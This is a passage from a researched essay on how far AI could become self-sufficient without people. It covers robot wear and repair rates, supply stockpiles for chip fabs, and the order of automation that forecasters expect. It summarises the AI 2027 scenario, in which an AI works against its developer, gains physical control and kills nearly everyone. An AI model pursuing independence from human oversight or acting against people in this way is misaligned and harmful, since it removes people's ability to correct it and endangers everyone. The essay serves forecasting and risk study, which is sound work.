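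The supply of neon, a gas used in many lithography lasers, was interrupted for longer. Two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's neon for chips until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 forced them to stop. Fabs carried on by using stocks, recycling gas and buying from other countries, especially China. An AI without people could use stocks and recycling equipment, but it could turn to new suppliers only if machines could run them.

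Blank wafers would be easy to stockpile. The fleet of a million accelerators that loses 10% a year would need about 3,700 wafers a year for replacements, if each accelerator has one large processor, about 60 processors fit on a wafer and 45% of them work. Even if memory and other chips needed ten times as many again, the total would be about 40,000 wafers a year, which weigh roughly 5 tons. Twenty years' worth would fit in a warehouse, though some might need cleaning or polishing again before use.

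Photoresist is a much bigger problem because it usually keeps for only six months to a year, even in cold storage. A fab with 20 years of wafers and no fresh photoresist would stop within about a year. An AI could stockpile some of the ingredients separately, but then it would need a plant to mix and test them. Spare parts fall in between, since steel lasts decades in dry storage but rubber seals slowly harden.

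Apart from fuel, newly mined metal is probably the least urgent need. A world without people would contain enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminum in cars, buildings and power lines. Robots that could collect this metal and melt it down would have enough for many years of repairs and a good deal of new construction before they had to mine more ore.

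## Who repairs the robots?

Robots that collect scrap metal, service turbines or replace GPUs will break down too, and today people do nearly all the repairs. Industrial arms can work for many years, but the hands on a humanoid robot may wear out after a month or two of heavy use. Frequent breakdowns wouldn't matter much if robots could quickly replace each other's worn parts, but so far they seem able to do little more than recharge themselves.

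People who write about self-sufficient AI seldom list robot upkeep as a separate step. They tend to list what robots would produce, such as chips or electricity, and to assume the robots will always be available to work. In her debate with Lee, Cotra mentioned robot maintenance only as one item in a list of jobs for general-purpose robots. Upkeep is easy to overlook because human workers eat, sleep and heal in their own time, and nobody counts that as part of running a fab. Robots need someone to repair them in a workshop.

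### What wears out

A typical robot joint contains an electric motor and a gear reducer, which turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Both wear out, and so do most of the parts around them.

| Part | What goes wrong | How hard the repair would be for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gear reducers | Teeth and bearings wear, so the joint becomes loose and the hand misses its target | Hard, unless the whole joint comes off as one piece |
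| Motors | Bearings wear, and heat damages the insulation on the wires | Much the same as for gear reducers |
| Batteries | Each charge takes away a little capacity | Easy, if the pack slides out |
| Cables | Repeated bending breaks the wires inside | Hard, because someone has to thread a new cable through the arm |
| Hands | Small gears, cords and joints wear out or snap | Easy to swap a whole hand, hard to fix a finger |
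| Sensors | Touch-sensitive skin tears, and cameras get dirty or shift | Cleaning is easy, and recalibration is mostly software |

Constant work wears out a robot's battery quickly. A charge lasts about 90 minutes to five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). A robot working 20 hours a day on a four-hour battery would need five charges a day. Lithium-ion batteries often lose around a fifth of their capacity after roughly 1,000 full charges, which this robot would reach in 200 days. It could keep using the old battery but would have to recharge more often.

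### How long robots last

Industrial arms are the most encouraging case. Many work in car factories for ten years or more, though technicians grease their gears and replace their cables. They stand in one place, draw power from the wall and repeat the same few movements. Mobile robots work under harder conditions. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses and still employs people to repair them, and driverless taxis return to depots where people clean and service them.

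Humanoids are too new for anyone to know how long they last. Dynamo, a venture capital firm that studied the accounts of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, reports that Agility assumes a five-year life for its humanoid, Digit. Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours in total for customers, according to GeekWire. One robot working 16 hours a day for five years would run for about 29,000 hours, so the fleet's total equals little more than two such lifetimes.

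Figure, another American company, ran its second humanoid model at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded sheet metal for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation, in ten-hour shifts, with "minimal hardware failures." It gives neither the number of failures nor the number of robots that shared the hours. The forearm failed most often. It had to fit parts for three directions of movement, a circuit board, and cables that moved with the wrist into a small space that got hot. Figure removed the board and the moving cables from its next model.

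The clearest figures on wear are for robot hands, and they indicate short working lives. 彭 (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse automation company Geek+. Dong said that hands from leading makers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, while a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that rate, a hand would last 30 to 63 days. A manager at another company said that some of its hands broke after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. Their maker, Inspire Robots, called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million grasps under load in tests.

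Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer, but Dong said they can't pick up the huge variety of goods in a warehouse. Geek+ chose three fingers for its latest robot, which left more room for sturdy motors and cables. Dong had a product to sell, but Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, also said in Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* that the more dexterous a hand has to be, the harder it is to make it robust.

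Most repair jobs would wear out a robot's hands more slowly than warehouse picking. The data center with 100,000 GPUs in the earlier example would have about 22 hardware interruptions a day. If each took 50 grasps to fix, one robot doing all the work would make 1,100 grasps a day, and its hands would last 9 to 15 months. Lifting heavy parts would shorten that.

Joints elsewhere in the body may improve sooner. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist, reports that Reflex Robotics is aiming for joints that survive 20 million bends. A joint that bent every three seconds without a break would reach that number in just under two years. According to the same summary, about 60% of humanoids collect data, take part in research or entertain people, which means that many have never done work that would wear them out.

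Better evidence should arrive soon. Agility became a public company in November 2026, and Black (2026) points out in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* that investors will now get quarterly reports, which may cover mechanical problems. The company has contracts to supply 1,000 of its newest Digit robots for three years, at about $100,000 per robot per year.

### How many robots would it take to repair the rest?

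Suppose every hour a robot works requires *s* hours of repair by another robot, and that *P* robots do productive work while *M* robots do repairs. The repair robots wear out too, so the fleet needs *s*(*P* + *M*) hours of repair for every hour it runs. The repair robots can supply *M* hours. Setting these equal gives *M* = *sP*/(1 − *s*).

| Repair hours per working hour (*s*) | Repair robots per 100 productive robots |
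|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 900 |
| 1 or more | No number is enough |

So the burden is light when repairs are quick, but grows very fast once *s* passes about a half. At *s* = 1, each repair robot creates as much repair work as it completes.

Nobody has published *s* for a fleet that repairs itself, but we can make a guess from Agility's costs. Dynamo reports that the company spends about $15,000 a year to service each Digit. If all of it went on technicians who cost $100,000 a year and worked 2,000 hours, each robot would get 300 hours of technician time. For a robot that worked 4,000 hours a year, *s* would be 300/4,000, or 0.075, and 100 productive robots would need about 8 repair robots. The money must also pay for parts, so the real *s* for human technicians is probably lower. But robots are slower than people at fiddly work. If they took ten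 times as long as the technicians, *s* would be 0.75, and the fleet would need three repair robots for every productive one.

The repair robots could also be a different kind of machine. For example, a cart could take a broken humanoid to a workshop where industrial arms repair it. If productive robots need *s* hours of repair per working hour and the arms need *r*, the number of arms needed for *P* productive robots becomes *M* = *sP*/(1 − *r*). With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05, 100 productive robots need about 53 arms instead of 100 more humanoids. Even at *s* = 1, when humanoids alone could never keep up with repairs, about 105 arms would be enough.

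Repair can't save every robot, so the fleet also needs replacements. If *N* robots each last *L* years, the fleet loses *N*/*L* of them a year. For 10 million robots, the service life makes an enormous difference:

| Service life | Replacements needed per year |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 million |
| 1 year | 10 million |
| 1 month | 120 million |
| 1 week | 520 million |

In the bottom row of the table, the AI would have to build more than five times as many robots each year as the world now builds cars, just to keep the fleet the same size.

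### Lee's elbow motor

Lee described a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week's work because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He thought such a robot would never pay for itself, even if it could do everything a person can. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself.

His doubts came partly from the limited spread of a much simpler machine. About six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee said he didn't know exactly why, but he suspected some mixture of unreliable machines, the human labor needed to maintain them and low profits.

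Starship's experience is fairly weak evidence about self-sufficient AI. A company that delivers lunches has to earn more from each robot than it spends on repairs, whereas an AI that depended on robots to survive could accept very expensive upkeep. The example is more relevant if the main problem was the difficulty of the repairs, but Lee's account doesn't separate that difficulty from the low profits.

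One reply to the elbow example is that an AI could simply replace robots when they broke. Lee agreed that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that failed every week. That would take 52,000 replacements a year, a large number but not an absurd one. But he thought an AI civilization would need tens of millions of bodies, and at that scale weekly replacement looks hopeless.

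A better reply is to replace only the motor. Suppose a robot works 100 hours a week and another robot spends one hour each week changing its elbow motor. Then *s* is 0.01, and the fleet needs 1% more robots. If the job takes ten hours, it needs 11% more. The AI would still have to make 520 million motors a year for 10 million robots, but if a motor weighs one kilogram and a robot weighs 60, that takes a sixtieth of the material needed to replace whole robots. The AI could also rebuild old motors, since a worn bearing doesn't ruin the magnets or the housing.

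This works less well if many parts fail at that rate. If 30 parts failed each week and each took an hour to fix, *s* would be 0.3 and the fleet would need 43% more robots. Lee's example is therefore a serious objection to robots that only a factory can repair, but a much weaker one to robots whose parts unplug.

Most of today's humanoids aren't that easy to take apart, but their makers could change this by putting each joint in a sealed module with one connector, using bolts that a simple gripper can turn, and avoiding cables that run through several joints. Lee made a similar suggestion for other machines, which people could redesign with bigger knobs for robots with clumsy hands. Not all robots need legs, either. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that wheeled robots can carry more weight and are less likely to fall over, though they can't climb stairs.

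### Can robots learn the fine touch that repairs need?

A technician can feel a connector click into place, or feel a badly started screw jam before the thread strips. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots will not learn this kind of skill from the data companies are now collecting.

Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands. They hoped that enough video would teach robots to use their hands, much as enough text had taught chatbots to write. Brooks replies that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record them and prepare them for a computer. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether the object is slipping.

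A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a Swedish laboratory experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped a match, couldn't pick it up from the table, fumbled with another, and took four times as long to finish.

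Brooks takes this as evidence that robots need a good sense of touch. But the woman did eventually light the match, though she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. If robots took four times as long as Agility's technicians, *s* would rise from 0.075 to 0.3, a large but tolerable increase. As with cables in a data center, a clumsy robot that broke one part while fixing another would be a worse problem than a slow one.

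Hardware is also a problem. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, which fits Dong's figures. Newman reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robot's fingertip, but none can withstand heavy use. A repair robot might therefore need its own sensors repaired often.

Brooks predicted in September 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids, though he has also sold thousands of them. Some makers already claim more than he expected. According to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*, 1X says its NEO robot can pick up single screws, use a screwdriver and plug in a USB-C charger. A repair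 robot needs these skills, but the manufacturer's list of tasks doesn't show how often the robot fails or how long the hand lasts.

Researchers are also working on ways to collect the missing touch data. Brooks praises an MIT group's device that mounts a robot hand beside the user's own. The user moves both hands together and feels some of the forces on the robot's joints, while the system records data from the robot hand's touch sensors. If methods like this work, his objection to learning from video will matter much less.

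### Are bodies or brains the tighter limit?

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots do so little useful work mainly because their control software isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly, and they could start repairing one another.

Some recent trials support her. In November 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT had six humanoids work a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. Four finished, according to *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026). Another couldn't get around a full trash can and walked out of the shop, and the last couldn't stock the shelves. Neither failure seems to have been caused by a worn part. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, likewise reports that the most advanced robots are very likely to fail at anything outside their training.

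Repairs are particularly difficult for robots because a broken robot is seldom in a standard condition. Its arm may be bent, or the head of a screw may have broken off. A robot that has practiced on a hundred intact elbow joints might not be able to handle a crushed one.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun agrees that humanoids aren't smart enough to be useful, but he doubts that the methods behind language models will fix this. Cotra, by contrast, expects physical skills to spread roughly the way language skills did. The startup Physical Intelligence has provided a little evidence for her view. Its robot nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't trained on.

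The trials are also very weak evidence of durability, because few parts wear out in 24 hours. AGIBOT's G2 robot has worked for longer in a tablet factory, where it handles 310 tablets an hour with a success rate above 99.9%, according to IIoT World. At exactly 99.9%, it would fail about once every three hours. Yicai reports that when the robots arrived in December 2025, AGIBOT had to fix dozens of problems with software, hardware and communications.

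Cotra is probably right that software is the main limit on the jobs a humanoid can do today. But better control software can only partly help a hand that wears out in a month. It could avoid falls and needless force and detect a failing bearing early, but the hand would still wear from thousands of grasps a day. Until hands last longer, even very capable AI would need a steady supply of replacements.

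### What a demonstration would have to show

Robots can already do some of their own upkeep. Live Science reports that IRON, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, goes to a charging cabin and plugs itself in when its battery is low. UBTECH has shown a humanoid that swaps its own battery pack. But charging is the most predictable maintenance a robot needs, and manufacturers can design both the robot and the charger around it.

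A convincing test would put a fleet of robots in a closed building with real work to do and a store of spare parts, and keep people out for a year. The robots would have to find faults without being told about them, replace the parts, check the results and go back to work. They would also have to repair the machines that did the repairs. If their hands lasted one to two months, a fleet of 100 robots would need roughly 600 to 1,200 hand changes during the year. The company would need to publish how many hours the robots spent on repairs, which would give a measured value of *s*, and how many robots the fleet gave up repairing.

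No public demonstration seems to come close to this. Even new robots need a lot of attention. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that a little over 80% of Figure's new humanoids pass their final inspection, after tests that include thousands of squats and shoulder presses. Someone has to find out what is wrong with the nearly one in five that fail.

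A year would also be too short to test gear reducers and other parts that can last much longer, though engineers could make those parts fail sooner by starting with worn robots. The test would still leave out the factories that make the spare parts, which raise all the problems of closure again.

### How long a fleet would last without repairs

If people stopped repairing robots and the robots couldn't do the repairs themselves, the hands of robots doing warehouse work would start to fail within a month or two. Hands on robots with lighter jobs might last about a year. Batteries would weaken over the same period, and industrial arms might last several years. An AI could extend these times by keeping most of its robots switched off as spares, though seals and batteries age in storage too.

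The fleet might also stop for reasons other than wear. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems*, by two Agility engineers, Bogle and Corpuz (2026), describes robots with limited onboard computing power, unreliable Wi-Fi and a connection to a control system in the cloud. If that system ran in the data center the robots maintained, a failure there could stop the robots that were supposed to fix it. An AI would need some robots that could work without the network, or a second data center that could take control.

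## In what order do scenarios and forecasters expect these steps?

In most published forecasts, AI systems first become better than people at AI research. They then direct people who do physical work, and robots later replace those people. Forecasters say much less about whether robots would take over data centers, power plants, fabs or mines first. They usually treat all four as one step and rarely mention robot upkeep.

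Distance from the AI itself, from data-center maintenance out to power, fabs and finally mines, is a poor guide to the order in which these tiers would be automated. An AI would usually need to secure its electricity before it needed to repair servers, and general-purpose robots might enter all four tiers at about the same time. The last people left might work for the chemical and machinery companies that supply the fabs, rather than in the mines.

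### Why AI research comes first

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine the next few years month by month, with a fictional company called OpenBrain in the lead. In the "race" ending, the darker of two, OpenBrain keeps using an AI despite signs that it is working against the company. By March 2027 AI can do the job of the best human coders, and by December it is much better than the best people at every mental task. It starts to transform factories only after that.

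Cotra expects the same order. On Planned Obsolescence, she forecasts that AI research will pass all three of her thresholds (adequacy, parity and supremacy) before AI production reaches the first. She reasons that the resulting AIs could learn new skills from far less data than today's systems need, so they would quickly pick up robot control, mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. The main work left would be putting AI in enough places and building enough robots.

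Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives more ordinary reasons. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does. Companies also have documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that show how people do mental work, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. An AI that works entirely in software also avoids physical complications, such as a part that sticks.

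Events so far fit this order. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Meanwhile, one of the six humanoids in AGIBOT's shop trial couldn't get around a trash can. But the forecasts are about when machines finish taking over each kind of work, not when they start. Rio Tinto, for example, was testing driverless trucks long before any chatbot could write a useful program.

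The forecasters are not independent of one another, either. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought's account of the industrial explosion and say they basically agree with it. Forethought thanks Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, for suggesting one of its methods. The forecasters' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

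### People as the AI's first hands

In *AI 2027*, the first big change to the physical economy comes in 2028, and people do most of the work. The United States and China set up special economic zones where an AI acts as central planner and the government waives most of the usual rules. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high pay. The AI gives them detailed instructions for building each factory through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

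Forethought makes AI-directed human labor the first of three stages. It comes before robot factories because it requires only better thinking. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI could watch them and give advice as they worked. Eventually people would be working about as efficiently as they can, and companies that wanted more physical labor would have to turn to robots.

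Binder also thinks that people might crowd into factories at first, because investors would want robots and automated plants right away but there would be few robots to build them. These investors would have to bid against everyone else for machine tools and construction workers.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many workers this would take. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Making 10 million a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The supply of gear reducers would also have to grow, because today's entire output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

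Denain and Rivière expect robots to help build more robots only after many capable ones are already at work. They assume ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge, so a superintelligent AI might expand production faster. The zones in *AI 2027* do, making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, but even they start with human builders.

This stage doesn't favor any tier, because an AI could guide a data-center technician, a lineman, a fab engineer or a miner through the same kind of glasses. It also doesn't make AI any more self-sufficient. In Cotra's terms, *h*, the share of output that would be lost without people, would stay at 100% in every tier, however much more each worker produced.

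### Robots that buy what they can't make

In *AI 2027*, robots first help build better factories, which make better robots, while the special economic zones buy materials and energy from the human economy. *AI 2027* compares this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and planes. Once the robot economy is about as large as the human one, people can no longer supply enough, and it has to find its own raw materials and energy. By then its factories have built large numbers of mining robots and solar panels in preparation.

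In the scenario, December 2027 is the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, even though the AI still depends on human labor then. By late 2029, only a few niche human industries still have anything to sell to the robots. In mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

In this scenario, the robots leave mining and power until late because people are still willing to sell ore and electricity, not because these industries are especially hard to automate. If people had refused to trade in 2028, the AI would have needed its own mines and power plants much sooner.

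*AI 2027* doesn't give data-center maintenance or chip fabrication steps of their own. Robots must be able to do both by mid-2030, or the AI's hardware would start to fail after it killed everyone. So within about two years, robots must learn to polish the mirrors for lithography machines, mix photoresist and do everything else on that list. The scenario attributes this to superintelligence and doesn't work through the details. That is reasonable in a story about politics and control, but it makes the scenario little help in deciding which tier would be hardest.

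In Forethought's second stage, robots gradually take over physical work until people do only the tasks where they have a strong advantage, and eventually none. Forethought expects replication to come from a large set of factories rather than from a single robot that copies itself. The factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set. Early robots might specialize in making more robots, because that would be their most valuable use.

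Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. It comes last because large factories eventually reach a limit on how fast they can build, and small machines can go faster. Halving the length of a cube's sides doubles its surface area per unit of volume, which lets it take in material faster for its weight. Self-sufficient AI would not have to wait for this stage, because people would no longer be necessary if robots could already do all physical work.

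Very fast growth could begin well before that point. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. This is a good reason to think that a few tasks that are hard to automate wouldn't prevent an industrial explosion. But an AI still couldn't do without people, because even an economy 20 times its present size could stop within weeks if nobody did the remaining task.

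### Could the factories come before superintelligence?

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the robot factories follow. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (also known as Plan A), published in July 2026, largely reverses this order. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

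In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, outlines a plan in which two governments take control of the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AIs under a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause when their AIs roughly match the greatest human experts. These AIs take over most white-collar jobs and produce extremely fast economic growth, which the governments confine to closely monitored zones.

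The physical economy therefore grows enormously for years before anyone builds superintelligence. It could grow even more, but governments negotiate "severe limits" on robot production, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

Astral Codex Ten gives no dates for when robots would start running power plants, fabs or mines. Even if Plan A gave exact dates, they would reflect what its authors want governments to allow more than which tier is easiest to automate. Governments following the plan might well keep people in the fabs longest, since it already calls for inspectors there. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, say it aims to keep the whole process reversible. Reversing it would be much harder once robots could run every tier alone.

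### How the forecasts treat each tier

| Source | Order of steps | Data-center maintenance | Power | Chip fabs | Mining and materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI research, people directed by AI, robots building robots | No step of its own | Bought from people until the robot economy is about as large as theirs | No step of its own | Bought from people, like power |
| Forethought | AI-directed human labor, robot factories, nanotechnology | Not ranked | Not ranked | Not ranked | Not ranked |
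| Planned Obsolescence | AI research, then AI production | Part of production | Part of production | Part of production | Part of production |
| Binder | AI that can do all mental work, then robots throughout industry | No step of its own | Among the slower sectors to expand | Chips for automation are a small share of output | About 1% of output, so unlikely to slow growth much |
| Astral Codex Ten on Plan A | Control of chips, expert-level AI and fast growth, then superintelligence | Chips move to inspected sites | No date for automation | Governments control the output from the start | No date for automation |

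*AI 2027* comes closest to ranking the tiers, but it ranks only two of them against the rest, and it bases that ranking on trade. Binder compares how fast industries could grow, not which could first run without people.

Surveys can combine even more developments in one scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, robots do every task in autonomous factories, and AIs also write award-winning novels and match highly competent chief executives. An economist who expected the factories but not the novels would have had to give the scenario a low probability.

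AI could do without people only once machines can run all four tiers alone and robots can repair one another. Automating the three faster tiers ten years earlier wouldn't bring that date forward. Cotra's forecast for AI production is therefore a forecast for the last tier to be automated, though she doesn't say which one that is.

### Would data-center maintenance come before power?

Data-center maintenance is a good guess for where AI companies will try robots first. The companies own the buildings, the work takes few people, and Microsoft and Meta are already testing robots there.

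But an AI preparing to live without people would need to secure electricity before it needed robots that could replace GPUs, because a data center on the public grid would probably lose power long before its servers wore out. Only a site with its own durable supply, such as solar panels and batteries, could leave power until later.

Repairing robots would be even more urgent than repairing servers. The hands of a humanoid robot in heavy use might last only a month or two, so robots would have to repair one another before they could take over any tier for long.

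An AI might also be able to keep a small power supply running long before it could build enough new plants to multiply. Hydro plants and solar farms already run for long periods with nobody on site. But Binder expects electricity generation to grow relatively slowly even with robot labor, because it is already a large part of the economy and new plants require a lot of equipment.

### Could robots automate all four tiers at once?

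Binder makes the clearest case that they could. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would also be able to operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a good sense of how objects move. People already do skilled work through remotely controlled machines. They have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and they have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. If an AI could replace the person at the controls, the same kind of machine could work in a mine or a fab.

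This argument has a gap. An animator needs to know how a falling cup looks, but not how hard to grip it. A surgeon who controls a robot has also spent a lifetime handling objects, and that experience may matter a lot. Brooks's point about the lack of touch data also applies here.

Binder's best reply is that a patient AI might do a great deal with a simple gripper, since amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Simple grippers also last much longer than humanoid hands, which would help with upkeep. But many of those amputees still have one hand, and a fab technician's job may leave less room for error than a farmer's.

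The forecast depends heavily on whether the tiers need the same breakthrough. Suppose each tier has a 50% chance of running without people by some date. If each depends on a separate breakthrough, the chance that all four are ready is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If one general-purpose robot would solve all four, the chance is 50%. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee arises because Cotra expects a common solution, while Lee expects a long tail of separate problems.

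Both are probably right about part of the work. Pulling out a pump, opening a valve and tightening a bolt are much the same in a power plant and a refinery, so a robot that learned these tasks in one could soon do them in the other. Experience at one plant helps less with getting a difficult chemical process to work at another, as Tokuyama found with its polysilicon plant in Malaysia. Robots would therefore probably spread through all four tiers together, with a few difficult plants delaying the rest.

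A shortage of robots would also make some steps come before others, even if the same robot could work anywhere. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. If the number were 30 million and each worked 2,000 hours a year, 10 million robots working 6,000 hours a year at a human pace could replace them. That is more than 600 times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025, not counting the robots needed for repairs.

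While robots were scarce, owners would send them where they earned the most. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could pay for itself in six weeks by replacing $30-an-hour labor. But a humanoid's hands last only about six weeks in warehouse work, so the real payback would take longer. Fabs and AI data centers could justify expensive robots more easily than most workplaces, because an hour of lost production costs them so much. A small factory that makes sawing wire would probably wait until robots were cheap.

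### Are mines already ahead of fabs?

Driverless trucks and trains carry ore across the Pilbara, while chip companies expect automated maintenance in about eight years. This suggests that mines will be able to run without people before fabs can.

But this compares transport in mines with repairs in fabs. Fabs automated their transport long ago, so neither industry is clearly ahead in transport, and people still do most of the repairs in both.

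Mines have some advantages for repair robots. A speck of dust won't ruin the next load of ore, and a badly repaired truck can go back to the workshop, so a fairly clumsy robot could still be useful. But Rio Tinto still needs thousands of workers in the Pilbara after years of using driverless trucks, so automating transport doesn't lead quickly to a mine without people.

Mining also matters less to the order than its place at the start of the supply chain suggests, because it is a small part of the economy and an AI could collect the same metals as scrap for years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical post on how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that as the best ores ran out, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much equipment for the same output, but that this would slow overall growth only slightly.

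Chips are more controversial. One commenter on that post suggested that advanced chip production might be the main limit on growth. The author replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that a shortage within a larger industry might not show up in the model. Another commenter asked whether only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, since older kinds don't need extreme ultraviolet lithography.

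The small share is not very reassuring for an AI that has to survive without people, because a fab stops without photoresist, however little photoresist costs. The companies that make such things are also likely to get robots late, because many are small, use unusual processes and keep their methods secret. Robots could probably dig quartz and melt down scrap copper before they could make a new lithography machine and the chemicals it needs, so mines may not come last.

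## How long could the gaps between the steps be?

Once AI can do every mental job, it might take anywhere from a few more years to several decades before it could do without people. Calculations of how fast robots and factories could multiply mostly point to a few years. But these calculations start from robots that already work well, and nobody knows how long it will take to develop such robots or to automate the last odd jobs that people do.

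### What forecasters expect

In January 2026 Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. He also gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Many other forecasts leave out physical work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only research at AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's survey of economists included autonomous factories, but combined them with prize-winning novels instead of treating them separately.

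In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Yes |
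| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of 50 years | Yes |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Probably |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | No |
| METR | 99% automation of AI research | Around 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens this century | No |

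The experts expect AI to automate desk work later than Cotra expects AI to need no people at all. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when very capable AI will arrive, rather than how long robots will take afterwards. Opinions can also change quickly. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil thought automating all remote work would take about another 30 years.

Cotra's forecasts imply a gap of roughly five years between AI supremacy in AI research and self-sufficiency. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. That would put supremacy around 2031, and she thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not by about 2036. She thinks deployment would lag skill by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies aren't heavily regulated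 and could take over the work of suppliers that were slow to automate.

Since then, AI research has sped up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI helped much. If research is now ahead of her earlier forecasts and robots aren't, the gap will be longer than those forecasts implied.

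Lee expects longer gaps. He thinks that a decade or more before robots could replace people cheaply, AI could run a society by giving those people instructions through earpieces. He expects 10 to 20 years between the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person and the production of 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

Few people have tried to calculate these gaps. Ho (2026) argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that forecasters should think harder about the physical side. Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that the industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion.

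### How fast could robots make more robots?

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the stock could double in about a year with today's physical technology, if cheap AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

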